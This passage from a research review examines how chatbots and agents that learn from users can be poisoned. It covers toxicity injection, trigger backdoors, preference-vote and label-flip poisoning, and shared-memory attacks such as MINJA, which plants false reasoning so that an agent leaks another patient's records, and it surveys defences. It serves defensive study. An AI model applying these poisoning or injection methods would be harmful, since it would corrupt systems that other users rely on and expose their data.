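- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages. It labelled 17 per cent negative, 1 per cent positive and 82 per cent neutral.
- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8 per cent of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn.
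- *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations.
- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 conversations by hand and found it in 30 of the 34 second messages from users.

Much of the gap comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count a user who rephrases a request or asks for missing detail as giving negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues told their model to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong. The broader definition gives an operator far more training data, but much of it is users continuing their work.

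User feedback is hard to identify even with a fixed definition. When two of Liu's team labelled the same messages as positive, negative or neither, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model GPT-4o-mini did worse. It found only 36 per cent of the feedback in full conversations, and 39 per cent of what it reported as feedback was something else. Shi and colleagues had better results with the larger GPT-4o. Its agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as good as the experts' agreement with each other.

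Every study that separates praise from complaint finds that praise is much rarer. If honest users praise one answer in 100, a troll who praises every answer produces as much positive feedback as 100 honest users who talk just as much. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would reduce the troll's influence, unless the troll has many accounts.

### Toxic requests and misplaced praise

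Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over WildChat. At least one of them flagged 10.5 per cent of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7 per cent. A manual check suggested that most of the messages flagged by a single classifier were toxic, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. "Toxic" is a misleading word for much of this material, because 89 per cent of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual. Most of the people who sent those messages probably wanted erotica and had no interest in damaging the chatbot.

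Jailbreak attempts are harder to count. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven well-known prompts that circulate online and found 9,845 uses. Adding up the users of each prompt gives 1,297, or at most 0.6 per cent of the roughly 205,000 internet addresses in the log, since some people may have used more than one prompt. The search undercounts jailbreak attempts because it leaves out those that people wrote themselves. Some of the activity was concentrated, with 211 users sending one of the prompts 3,903 times.

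*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) gives a larger figure. It covers 2.2 million conversations from WildChat and five other collections, and treats any conversation with toxic user messages as a jailbreak attempt. About 5 per cent of the conversations met this definition, and in a third of those the chatbot's replies were toxic too. This method counts users who merely swear and misses those who politely ask for something dangerous.

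A chatbot that learns from reactions can learn the wrong lesson when users thank it for answering requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues saw such thanks when they read through examples, and they found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the praised answers followed jailbreaks, while in WildChat praise tended to follow well-written, demanding requests. Praise is therefore better evidence of a good answer on a site where people come to get work done than on one where they come to test models.

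Complaints can also mislead, because users sometimes object when a model rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues found only 572 such complaints in about 186,000 pieces of feedback (0.3 per cent), but they had a large effect on a small reward model. With those labels corrected, the model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4 per cent of test cases, compared with 28.5 per cent without the correction. The uncorrected model was also better at favouring helpful answers to harmless questions (97 per cent, compared with 72), which suggests that it had learned to give low scores to refusals of any kind.

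Refusals make up less than 1 per cent of the replies in WildChat, according to Liu and colleagues, so a few hundred wrong labels may have been a large part of what the reward model learned about them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because leaving out an unrelated step, which added more examples of praise, also cut the refusal score, to 68.3 per cent. Still, Han and colleagues saw the same tendency at Meta, where a reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. The users did not coordinate and each only wanted an answer, but together they taught the reward model something a troll might have tried to teach it on purpose.

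### Attackers who look normal

All these counts rely on something visible, such as an offensive word, a known jailbreak or a vote that crowdworkers disagree with. A careful attacker can avoid the first two. The coin-flip attack from *LLM Hypnosis* needs only a polite prompt and a thumbs-up, so BlenderBot 3's classifier would probably not have flagged it. Crowdworkers might object to the false statement, but only if they knew it was false and it was in the small sample they checked.

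The style of a message is little help in identifying an attack. Creo and colleagues compared toxic and ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary, length and predictability, and found mostly negligible differences. They conclude that real jailbreaks are no more complex than normal chat and may have reached a natural ceiling in complexity. They can't establish this from their data, because they selected the attempts by toxicity, which would exclude a sophisticated attack in clean language. They also sampled conversations from two events at the hacker conference DEF CON where people probed chatbots. Most were ordinary questions or tests of what the system could do, probably in preparation for later attempts.

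The share of people trying to poison a chatbot could therefore be higher or lower than the 26 per cent of conversations that were adversarial. Many people in that group were just being rude, and a patient attacker would have been in the other 74 per cent. WildChat is even weaker evidence about poisoning, because its users reached OpenAI's models through somebody else's website and had little chance of changing them. People who know that their votes will shape the next release have more to gain from voting dishonestly.

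## Experiments that poison conversations and ratings

Counting hostile users doesn't show how much a chatbot would learn from them. Researchers measure that by playing the attacker. They train one copy of a model on honest data and another on the same data with hostile items mixed in, then compare the two. Experiments of this kind on imitation and on ratings show that a hostile minority can change a model. The size of the minority needed varies widely between experiments, in large part because it depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

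### Poisoned conversations

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) attacked two small chatbots that learned by imitating their users. One was BART, a 140-million-parameter language model that the team had turned into a chatbot by training it on 13,118 dialogues from websites for English learners. The other was a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, a predecessor of the system that Meta later put online. Experiments on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other chatbots played the users. The team generated 24,000 ten-message conversations for each attacked chatbot, and each training run used 60,000 examples from these conversations.

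The attacker's program could write only the user's side of a conversation, but that is enough to write every reply the model learns from it. The operator cuts each conversation into training examples, which consist of a context (the last three messages) and a reply for the model to learn. The replies always come from users, since a bot that trained on its own messages would reinforce its own mistakes. The bot's politeness helps the attacker, because answering a friendly message with an insult creates an example that trains the next version to do the same.

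The first attack aimed at general toxicity. In a chosen share of the conversations, called the injection rate, the program insulted the bot at every turn. The team then sent the retrained bots ordinary and toxic test messages and counted how often a classifier judged the reply toxic:

| Injection rate | BART, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
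|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% | 60.5% | 40.1% |

The insults used for these figures came from a chatbot that the team had trained on toxic Reddit comments, so they fitted the conversation. Insults picked at random from a collection of abusive tweets had much less effect. At an injection rate of 30 per cent, BART gave toxic replies to only 1.5 per cent of ordinary messages. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table, because the classifier missed about a third of the toxic comments in a separate test.

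At an injection rate of 1 per cent, BART answered almost 10 per cent of toxic messages with toxic replies, but a polite user would hardly notice the attack. An operator who tested the new version only with polite messages would therefore miss most of the change.

The second attack planted a backdoor. The program sent a harmless message containing an uncommon word (the trigger), waited for the bot's answer, and then replied with an insult. Because the context reaches back three messages, the trigger and the insult ended up in the same training example. At an injection rate of 10 per cent, BART gave a toxic answer to 75 per cent of harmless messages that contained the trigger and to 1.3 per cent of those that did not. At 5 per cent the trigger worked about half the time, and at 1 per cent almost never.

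With the same insults, the trigger never worked on more than about 8 per cent of messages to BlenderBot. With more repetitive insults, it worked 71 per cent of the time at an injection rate of 10 per cent and 99.5 per cent of the time at 30 per cent. Repetition makes an association easier for the model to learn, but it also lets an operator find the hostile messages by searching for duplicates.

Weeks and colleagues credit BlenderBot's resilience to its earlier training on dialogues chosen for empathy and other desirable traits. That may be right, but the two bots also differed in size and in how the team retrained them, and either difference could explain part of the result. The team updated BART's weights after every 8 examples and BlenderBot's after every 128, so BART went through 16 times as many updates, though smaller ones.

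The backdoor probably needs less data than the general attack because honest users hardly ever write the trigger word, so the training data contains almost no examples that would counteract the poisoned ones.

Both bots are tiny by current standards. The team found that toxicity filters stopped most of the damage until the attacker reworded the insults. Larger models can learn backdoors from a much smaller share of hostile data. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reliably learned to recommend a particular antidepressant when a trigger appeared in a counselling conversation, although less than 0.6 per cent of the exchanges in the training data were hostile. That attacker inserted examples directly into the data, so the lower rate may reflect the greater access as much as the larger models. Some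 experimental systems also update their weights on a user's messages during the conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that in hostile conversations this raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points.

### Poisoned ratings

Early experiments on poisoned ratings gave the attacker more access than an ordinary user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model's training data to plant a backdoor that let a trigger phrase unlock harmful answers. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues injected ready-made preference pairs. By contrast, the coin-flip attack of Hillel and colleagues requires only prompts and votes.

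Some arithmetic shows why the coin flip matters. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true one otherwise. An upvote raises the model's internal score for the false answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which shrinks to nothing as the answer becomes certain. But the attacker can cast that vote only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability p. The average push from one attempt is therefore proportional to

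p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Downvotes on the true answer follow the same formula, because making one of two answers less likely makes the other more likely. An attacker therefore gains most from a prompt for which the model is equally likely to give either answer.

Models follow such instructions fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 per cent of attempts, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did so in 47 per cent. Zephyr, which is the same size as Qwen, included the false answer in 68 per cent of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it. Hillel and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on this first step of the attack. They ran the training step on the two smaller models, and their main results are for Zephyr.

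The 200 hostile examples in the standard training set of 2,000 simulated the attacker's record, with upvotes on false answers and downvotes on true ones. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users. After tuning with KTO, the team tested the model in two ways, by offering it a true and a false option and by asking open-ended questions:

| What the attacker tried to plant | False or insecure option chosen | Appears in open-ended answers |
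|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for the invented animal came from prompts that also contained the question later users would ask. Random guessing would select the false option half the time, so 51 per cent means the model had gone from almost always right to about as accurate as chance.

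When the team asked openly what the animal was, the tuned model answered much as it had before. Adding more poison did not change this, even when 40 per cent of 5,000 examples were hostile. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, false content appeared in 16 per cent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that still more poison would bring the open-ended results level with the forced-choice ones, but a single run at that level is weak evidence. People mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions, so for invented facts the attack as tested is much weaker than the forced-choice results suggest.

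The team also simulated a more powerful attacker, who could put upvoted false answers to plain questions directly into the training data. When these again made up 10 per cent of 2,000 examples, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of forced choices and repeated it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can therefore implant a false fact, but an ordinary user has more difficulty doing so because what the model learns from an odd prompt about random choices carries over poorly to a plain question.

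Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60 per cent of open-ended answers with only 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model can already do than to teach it something new. The model had seen plenty of code that connects to a website without checking that the site is genuine, so the votes only had to make it write such code more often. This code usually runs without errors, so honest programmers might upvote it too.

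The poisoning had no noticeable effect on general ability. Scores on a short test of knowledge across many subjects barely changed, so an operator who relied on such a test would have released the poisoned model.

The effects were much smaller when the team replaced KTO with DPO and kept the same data. The model chose the false option about the animal in 11 per cent of cases and repeated the claim in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11 per cent is much closer to the original 5 per cent than to 51 or 65. (Their wording may mean a rise of 11 percentage points, which would still leave a large gap.)

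The DPO formula suggests a reason. Training only has to widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and it can do so by making the rejected answer much less likely. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one give the same gap of 4 as +2 and −2, but the −1 means that the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its own results. With 10 per cent of the pairs poisoned, its models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts.

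An operator still can't rely on DPO for protection. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 8 per cent of the preference data was enough to attack a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on one of three tasks, and the planted behaviour persisted through longer DPO training. The outcome evidently depends on the task and how the attacker builds the preference pairs, as well as on the training method.

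### Whether the share or the number matters

Honest votes can dilute a few hundred hostile ones if an attack needs a certain share of the data, but not if it needs only a certain number of hostile items. Weeks and colleagues' experiment can't show which it needs, because every training set was the same size, so the share and the number rose together.

Hillel and colleagues varied the number and share of hostile examples separately for the false news. In the standard set-up, with 200 hostile examples among 1,800 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 81 per cent of the time. With 100 among 10,000, the figure was 73 per cent. Cutting the hostile share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while also halving the number, lowered the attacker's success rate by only eight percentage points. They think this happens because the hostile examples all push the model in one direction, while honest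 votes on other subjects push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them.

This result has two limitations. It comes from forced choices, in which the attack looked strongest. The model also chose the false headlines 34 per cent of the time before any attack. Hillel and colleagues think this noisy starting point made the attacker's task harder, but it can also help the attacker. Going from 34 to 73 per cent multiplies the odds of the false answer by about five. The same increase in odds would raise a baseline of 5 per cent to only about 22 per cent.

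The largest experiments on the question concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before it is made into an assistant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

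A second set of runs trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. With poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. That would also fit BART's greater vulnerability in the earlier experiment.

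Learning from users happens after pretraining, so Souly and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on example answers, are more relevant here. Their backdoor made Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data included 1,000 harmless examples or 100,000. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

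In these fine-tuning runs, the training set always contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and only the number of harmless instructions increased. As in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the added honest data had little to do with the attacker's subject.

The share of poisoned data seems to matter more when honest data cover the same topic as the attack. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and kept the poison at a fixed share of the text. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, and so on about 20 times as much poison. If only the amount of poison mattered, the bias should have been much stronger in the largest model, but it was roughly the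 same at every size. Ordinary web text also discusses aircraft makers, so the competing material grew along with the poison. The bias may also have reached a ceiling, since it was most stable at the higher poisoning rates.

General damage follows the share as well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting ordinary text, without planting any particular behaviour. The loss of quality was approximately

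C × (poisoned share)^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. This agrees with the general-toxicity attack on BART, which had little effect on ordinary messages until the attacker controlled a large part of the conversations.

All these results would make sense if an attack's success depended mainly on the hostile share of the data on its subject. Suppose a service collects ten million votes, including 20 from honest users on answers about an obscure company. An attacker who adds 100 votes on those answers controls 0.001 per cent of all votes but 83 per cent of those about the company. On a subject with 10,000 honest votes, the same 100 would be about 1 per cent. The experiments make this explanation plausible but don't test it directly. Hillel and colleagues, for example, didn't add honest votes about the invented animal to see how many would cancel the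 attack.

An operator can also make the attacker's share of all votes matter by training on a random sample of fixed size. If the service with ten million votes trains on 100,000 of them, an attacker who casts 100 can expect about one to reach the model, and would have to cast about 10,000 to get 100 into the training data.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied how few labels an attacker would need to corrupt by choosing them well. Their attacker can't add data but can swap which of two answers a comparison marks as preferred. They analysed a simplified form of DPO, in which the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this setting, swapping a given label changes the training signal by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. If the model favours the preferred answer with 90 per cent confidence, the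 original label pulls towards it with a strength of 0.1 and the swapped label pulls away with a strength of 0.9, a total change of 1. At 50 per cent confidence, both strengths are 0.5, so the total change is still 1.

Each label therefore acts like an arrow with a fixed length and direction, and the attacker looks for a few arrows that add up to the desired change. On comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one search method found the 7 target labels among 50, given a suitable setting. A faster method, tested on 401 comparisons with 10 labels to find, worked better when the arrows pointed in more varied directions.

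The team had picked those labels first and then defined the attacker's goal as the result of swapping them. The test therefore shows that a computer can find a small attack when one exists, but not how often small attacks exist for harmful goals on real models. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack of a given size can succeed.

An ordinary user can add new votes but can't swap other people's. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a similar split in the literature between attacks that inject many pairs and attacks that make a few well-chosen swaps. The attacker in this theory wants the model to match a chosen target in all its behavior, which is a much bigger change than planting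 one response to one phrase. That difference would explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough for a model of any size.

### How far the results apply to today's products

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attack's efficiency (its success relative to the amount of poisoned data) from its persistence (how well it survives later training and other changes). Most of the results above concern efficiency. Persistence matters just as much for a chatbot that learns from its users, because the operator keeps retraining the model and each round could weaken what an attacker planted earlier.

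Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of poisoning persist through later training. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching runs, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been spread through the data. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training a model receives before release. Graf and colleagues gave their biased models ordinary instruction training and found that the smallest kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a more persistent attack. The researchers poisoned the reasoning examples used to train a 3-billion-parameter model, then trained it with DPO on 10,000 clean examples of mathematical reasoning. The attack became less effective but still succeeded more than half the time,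 and the clean training also lowered the model's benchmark scores.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues' models had about 7 billion. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in Souly and colleagues' study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour than writing gibberish. Souly and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to poison, because they learn more from each example and their larger datasets give an attacker more places to insert text. Graf and colleagues' instruction-training result suggests the opposite, at least for biases that a model picks up early.

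Commercial learning loops also differ from the laboratory versions in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Hillel and colleagues used votes as the only training signal and could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. Other training signals, such as those OpenAI uses, could limit the effect of false votes. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo used a commercial model, but the researchers supplied the whole training set and did not have to get hostile votes past an operator's checks.

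The experiments count hostile examples but not the people or accounts behind them, so it is also hard to infer from the results how much effort an attack would take. One person could easily cast by hand the 100 or 200 votes that changed forced choices and code. The 5,000 hostile examples behind the 16 per cent result would take automation, many accounts, or a lot of patience, and an operator would notice them more easily.

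Weeks et al. and Hillel et al. each measured the result of a single round of training. In a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, honest users could vote against the poisoned model's false statements or insecure code before the next update. The attacker could also return, and would find the planted behaviour easier to upvote because the model now produces it more often without a special prompt. Which side gains over several rounds probably depends on how many honest users ask about the subject and recognise the answer as wrong.

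## Experiments that poison stored memory

An assistant with persistent memory can learn between releases without retraining, but a false note in that memory can mislead it through the same mechanism that makes useful notes helpful.

### How an assistant learns with fixed weights

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this kind of learning on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each, an AI agent (a model that can use tools as well as talk) served a customer played by another model and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. The agent attempted every task four times, starting with an empty memory.

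After each conversation, a program told the agent whether it had succeeded. In one version, the program also supplied the correct actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a rule of the form "when this situation arises, do this" and attached a question that a future agent might ask. On later attempts, it searched the memory with a description of the customer's request, read the rules it retrieved and decided whether to follow them.

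Without memory, the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts. It reached 10.3 per cent when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0 per cent with corrections. Corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. The tasks recurred, so these gains show that the agents improved at situations they had already met, not at new kinds of task. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, Spark.

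Agents can also share what they learn. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts when it read a finished set of rules that Claude had written. Spark is built to share lessons across users and models, so one customer's correction can help all later customers, but a hostile customer's false correction could also reach them. Spark automatically filters out malicious and low-value notes, but nobody reviewed the notes by hand, and the feedback in the experiment was always correct.

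### Private memories and planted notes

A user who fills a private memory with false notes mostly harms their own assistant. False notes can also be saved without any intent to deceive. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the assistant in a new one. The saved notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had.

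Outsiders can also plant notes in somebody else's assistant, and companies have been trying to. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, in fields including health and finance.

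This is a count of attempts. Microsoft says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't say how many people clicked or how many memories changed. The count also leaves out instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often hidden content of that sort works. They attacked two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, through material the agents read during normal work. About half the attacks succeeded, meaning the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it ended up in memory. An agent may save such content because the content includes an instruction to do so, or because the agent has a vague standing instruction to keep anything important. It may also save the content while summarising a long conversation or turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. The agent that saved and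 consulted notes more readily was easier to attack.

Many defences target prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions that the model mistakes for its user's. Dash and colleagues found that these defences protected only partially, because a false statement presented as an ordinary fact contains no command to detect. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that agents which resisted attacks within a single exchange were still vulnerable to content planted for later use, especially when it was planted in reusable procedures.

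### Attacks on a shared memory

A shared memory is the closest match to poisoning a model's weights, because one user can reach all the others.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack on shared memory in which the attacker can only ask questions and read the answers. The team tested it on agents built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o that looked up medical records, shopped online or answered multiple-choice questions. For each new question, an agent retrieved the three to five most similar past questions, along with the reasoning it had used to answer them, as examples to follow.

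Suppose an attacker wants the agent to give out patient B's data when somebody asks about patient A. The attacker asks ordinary questions about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up B instead. The agent includes this explanation in its reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then repeats the questions, shortening the explanation each time, while the agent keeps following the pattern in its earlier answers. Eventually the memory contains innocent-looking questions paired with false reasoning, and the agent is likely to retrieve them when another user asks about A.

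For each target, the attacker used 10 or 15 questions, mixed with 30 or 50 from honest users. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's questions produced the intended false reasoning, and the agent later applied it to 76.8 per cent of test questions about the target. The share of test questions affected ranged from 57 per cent for one set of medical records to 99 per cent for a shopping agent. The medical and shopping agents answered unrelated questions about as well as before, so a general quality test would have missed the attack.

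Dong and colleagues then varied the number of honest questions while keeping the number of hostile ones the same. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Data | 25 honest questions | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MIMIC-III) | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Medical records (eICU) | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Online shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

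None of the honest questions mentioned the target. They may have helped in the first case because questions about MIMIC-III are short and similar whichever patient they concern, so honest records could displace the false ones in the search results. In the other two cases, four times as many honest questions made little difference. As with poisoned votes, honest data seems to protect a system mainly when it resembles what the attacker targets.

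*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that supports this, using 50 versions of the attack on a medical agent. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent against Llama 3.1. When the memory already held six honest records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 7 per cent and zero, respectively. They rose to 38 and 27 per cent when the agent retrieved up to ten records instead of three.

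Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would rarely work in a hospital system with millions of records, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. It covered one pair of patients and one question, and the attacker sent only two to four messages. The agent also compared questions by spelling rather than meaning, which favoured honest records containing the patient's number. Most of a hospital's records would concern other patients, and a patient nobody had asked about would have no honest records to protect against the attack.

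Newer attacks need less preparation. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes one that takes a single message and affects answers to questions about a whole topic. According to Lin and colleagues, it succeeded 35.6 per cent of the time on one memory system, counting only cases where the system both retrieved the note and acted on it. Other published attacks are less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one that must store the same text hundreds of times and would therefore fail on a system that removes duplicates.

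### Defences

Giving each user a separate store stops one user's notes from directly reaching another. Lin and colleagues describe tests by Mudgal and colleagues on a pooled memory that returned one person's notes to another. Splitting the pool, filtering notes by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each stopped this. The tests concerned leaks of private information, but a false note would have to reach another user in the same way. Separate stores don't protect a user whose account someone has hijacked, or who clicks on a link of the kind Microsoft found.

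They also give up the benefits of shared learning. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which users share reusable experience while the system keeps their personal preferences separate. MINJA's false records look like reusable experience, so this separation alone would not stop them.

Another approach is to inspect material before saving it. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag hostile questions. When the prompt described their attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 hostile questions about MIMIC-III but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agents. When asked to flag anything risky, it caught 123 and 53 respectively, but it also flagged 34 of 50 honest questions about MIMIC-III.

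Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave each candidate note a trust score, based partly on a model's own assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave all 82 a perfect score, although 54 of them were poisoned.

Inspection is harder still when no single note is harmful, because checking notes one at a time can't reveal what the agent will conclude from several together. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 1,227 attacks on ten models. Without a defence, the false notes changed a model's behaviour in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Checks at the time of saving stopped many openly harmful notes, but were much less effective when the attacker spread a false claim over several harmless-looking notes or wrote a note that mattered only in a particular later situation.

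A record of each note's source would at least distinguish a user's own words from text from a web page. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to store the source with every note, along with a risk score and whether the user has confirmed it. If a new note contradicted an old one, the system would ask the user before saving it. TechRadar gives no test results. Lin and colleagues cite work by Karunanidhi in which penalizing untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy but also shut out legitimate information. In an attack like MINJA, the source record would correctly show that the note came from an ordinary user. This would help the operator find everything else that user had added, but it would not reveal that the note was false.

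Keeping facts separate from instructions limits what a note can make an agent do. Lin and colleagues review several systems, including CaMeL, that restrict how far untrusted text can influence an agent's use of tools. This should help against notes that contain instructions. It is less useful against MINJA, which plants a false claim about where a patient's data is stored that the agent then acts on as fact.

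There is little evidence on whether making stored notes expire helps. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues designed their filter to trust notes less as they aged, but their experiments did not really test this feature, because one run stored nothing and the other gave every stored note the maximum score. Dong and colleagues argue that expiry would do little against an attacker who can plant a note just before the victim asks a question. Expiry could even help the attacker by removing the old honest records that protected the targeted patient in the later test.

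Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. TechRadar points out that many users never look, and neither source measures how often a review catches a planted note. In a shared memory, most notes come from other people, so a user can't recognise the false ones and the operator would have to review the notes instead.

Defences also affect honest users. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Together they increased the number of tokens by 4.5 per cent and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. One defence, which used a model to check each retrieved note, removed only 2.2 per cent of the notes, but the removals affected 15 per cent of questions. A blind review of 50 sampled removals found nothing in the content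 to justify 48 of them. The conversations contained no source labels and the software treated everything as coming from the user, which is the only reason the check on sources appeared harmless.

### Memory compared with weights

An operator can delete a false note, but not a change to a model's weights. Deleting the note may not undo its effects, however, because agents summarise old notes and derive new ones from them. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which removing harmful procedures from an agent's memory recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those procedures recovered more of the performance, but not all of it.

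Deleting all the derived notes can also destroy much useful material. In a test by Ameur and colleagues, also described in the survey, deleting 1 per cent of the messages in a set of conversations erased 73 per cent of the derived notes when each note summarised a whole session. Scores on questions about the conversations fell by half. When each note covered only four messages, the same deletion erased 3.8 per cent of the notes and scores barely changed. The operator must also find the false note first. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method intended to do this by tracing harmful behaviour back to the notes responsible.

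Speed helps an attacker who poisons stored memory, because a new note can affect the next conversation. Dash and colleagues found that once agents have decided to write a note, they typically save it without any check. Weight updates are slower, and according to Tablan and colleagues, each one requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Even Cursor, with its rapid updates, tests each version before releasing it.

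An operator could handle a shared memory similarly by collecting new notes, testing the agent with them and only then making them available to everyone. Mistral Large improved when given Claude's finished rules, which shows that a memory can be useful even when agents cannot add to it. However, one user's correction would take longer to help the next user.

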